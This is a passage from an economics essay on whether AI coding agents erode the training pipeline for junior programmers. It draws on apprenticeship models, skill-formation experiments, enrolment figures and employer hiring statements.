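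If AI alone produces work worth $60,000 a year and a trained programmer with AI produces $200,000, the ratio is 3.3. If better AI raises what it produces alone to $100,000, the programmer with AI must produce about $272,000 to keep the guarantee. Nobody has measured this ratio for programmers. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes remedies such as trainees agreeing to work for lower pay after they qualify, or government grants and loans. Rayo also suggests that universities could teach more, so that graduates start above the floor.

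*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people learn from the tasks that firms leave to them. The same economy can settle into either of two patterns. In one, skilled managers use AI to create new work, and beginners learn from it and become skilled managers themselves. In the other, firms automate the beginners' work, and beginners learn much less. Lower pay for one trainee would not solve this problem, because no single firm has much effect on how much the whole industry's workers learn. Cheaper AI helps in the first pattern but does harm in the second. Afrouzi and colleagues therefore recommend taxing the profits from automation, rather than all use of AI, and subsidising the creation of new tasks.

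### Learning from weaker mentors

Training can get worse even if every junior finds a job. In Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, novices learn practice-based knowledge by working beside an expert and end up about as skilled as that expert. Every novice wants to work for the best experts, so those experts have more applicants than places.

Suppose ten novices start work, and each eventually becomes as skilled as the expert who trains them. Four join an expert with a skill of 10 and six join experts with a skill of 6, so the next generation's average skill is 7.6. AI then does half of the novices' work for the best expert, who keeps only two of them. If the other two join the weaker experts, all ten still have jobs, but the average falls to 6.8. But if AI also saves the best expert enough supervision time to run three projects with two novices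 each, she trains six novices and the average rises to 8.4.

Ide thinks the early evidence fits the first case better, but that evidence consists of employment figures and anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms. If that reading is right, the effect on the experience premium is mixed. The few people who trained with the best engineers would become more valuable, while programmers with ten years' experience would on average have learned less and might earn less.

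### Do people learn less when AI writes the code?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial run for Anthropic, which sells coding agents and had no obvious interest in a result unfavourable to them. The trial recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI chatbot that saw their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

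The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster. The difference in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and the typical AI user only one.

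Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and grouped AI users by what they did:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
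| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able participants may have asked better questions. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the trial is about learning a new tool, which senior programmers also have to do. Average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience. If AI slows everyone's learning, the pay advantage of experienced programmers could grow or shrink.

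*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a later experiment with 55 programming students. Students with AI scored 89% on the coding tasks, compared with 69% for students without it, but they scored lower on recall of the code, at 41% compared with 53%. Remembering code may matter less if agents will write most of it.

AI helped people learn in another trial. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On tests taken without AI, those who had been allowed to use it for the essay task scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Students who had AI write for them submitted better essays at first but had no advantage in the essays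 they wrote unaided a week later.

The different instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, whereas Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could. A junior with a deadline is usually in the same position as Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of patent lawyers in which practice with an AI drafting tool improved seniors' later unaided work but not juniors'. If the same is true of senior and junior programmers, AI would widen the skill gap between them.

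All of these experiments lasted hours or days, but becoming a senior programmer takes years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, except for those who had reached elite student contests. The study doesn't establish whether AI held the others back or people who were already struggling relied on it more. In *AI literacy over tool design* (2026), Azimi found that students in a course at Delft University of Technology did equally well on assignments with a restricted AI tutor and with unrestricted AI. Students who had set their own rules for using AI did better with both.

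### Fewer students are choosing computing

In fall 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at US four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrolment barely changed. Business Standard, reporting on the same release, says enrolment fell over two years by 18% in undergraduate computing programmes and 27% in graduate ones. These figures imply that the undergraduate decline roughly doubled in the second year, while the graduate decline slowed from about 19% to 10%.

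AI is one of several likely causes of the graduate decline. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions affordability and limits on federal loans. Tighter immigration rules have also made American degrees less attractive to foreign students.

The decline follows a boom in which the number of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024. An 18% drop from that level would still leave about two and a half times as many as at the start of the decade. At the University of Tennessee, undergraduate computer science enrolment fell by 17% in 2025, to 555, but that was still nearly double the 291 enrolled in 2015 (MarketWatch, 2026).

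A student who starts a degree in 2026 will graduate around 2030 and could be a senior programmer around 2035. If fewer students enroll, the smaller graduating classes should at first support junior pay and only later make senior programmers scarcer. The economist Richard Freeman found a similar delay among American engineers in the 1970s. Students avoided engineering when starting pay was poor, and the small classes that graduated four years later earned more.

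### Who is hiring beginners

An Associated Press analysis found that about 7.1% of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates are unemployed (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026, *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*). SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, put the rate for all new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026. Colleges told Hollingsworth and Forster that most computing graduates find jobs, but increasingly at small businesses that want help with AI instead of at technology giants. One graduate joined a civil engineering firm that wanted an AI "evangelist", and a forestry company contacted Georgia Tech looking for similar help.

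These jobs could produce good programmers, since beginners may get more responsibility and learn what the business needs. But beginners may have no senior engineer to learn from, which is Ide's concern. The civil engineering firm's recruit left after a year for an AI start-up.

Some large companies also want more beginners. IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including software developers, but it did not say how many people it would hire. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, argued that companies that stop hiring juniors will later have to poach mid-level staff, who cost more and take longer to learn the company's systems. This is a sensible answer to Becker's problem, because knowledge of IBM's own systems is worth less to a rival. Although Amazon has been cutting jobs, Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, called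 replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", arguing that in ten years nobody would have learned anything.

Other employers want colleges to do more of the training. Georgia Tech spent a month teaching students what AT&T required before they interned at the company, and a Tulane professor told Hollingsworth and Forster that companies now expect graduates to be ready for middle management. The Computing Research Association has urged industry leaders to keep hiring beginners, warning that companies will otherwise lack mid-level staff within a few years.

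### Why the shortage may never come

If AI helps juniors learn faster, the industry needs fewer of them. In the example of 100 seniors, a cut of a fifth in junior intake does no harm if the share of juniors who go on to become seniors rises by a quarter, because

0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

In Friebel and colleagues' model, faster learning permanently lowers the number of juniors per senior. If seniors' knowledge is specific to one firm, faster learning also narrows the pay gap between seniors and juniors. Low junior hiring could therefore be a sign that training has improved, but the trials give little reason to expect faster learning among juniors who hand most of their work to an agent.

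Agents may also take over senior work before a shortage develops. In the example, there are only 5% fewer seniors ten years after the cut, so a 5% fall in demand over that decade would cancel the effect on pay. AI models are improving quickly at some work that takes judgment, such as choosing research experiments. A junior who starts today needs about five years to become a senior, so an employer who expects agents to do most senior work by then has little reason to train one. If many employers expect this and are wrong, seniors will be scarce for years, because new ones will also take about five years to train.
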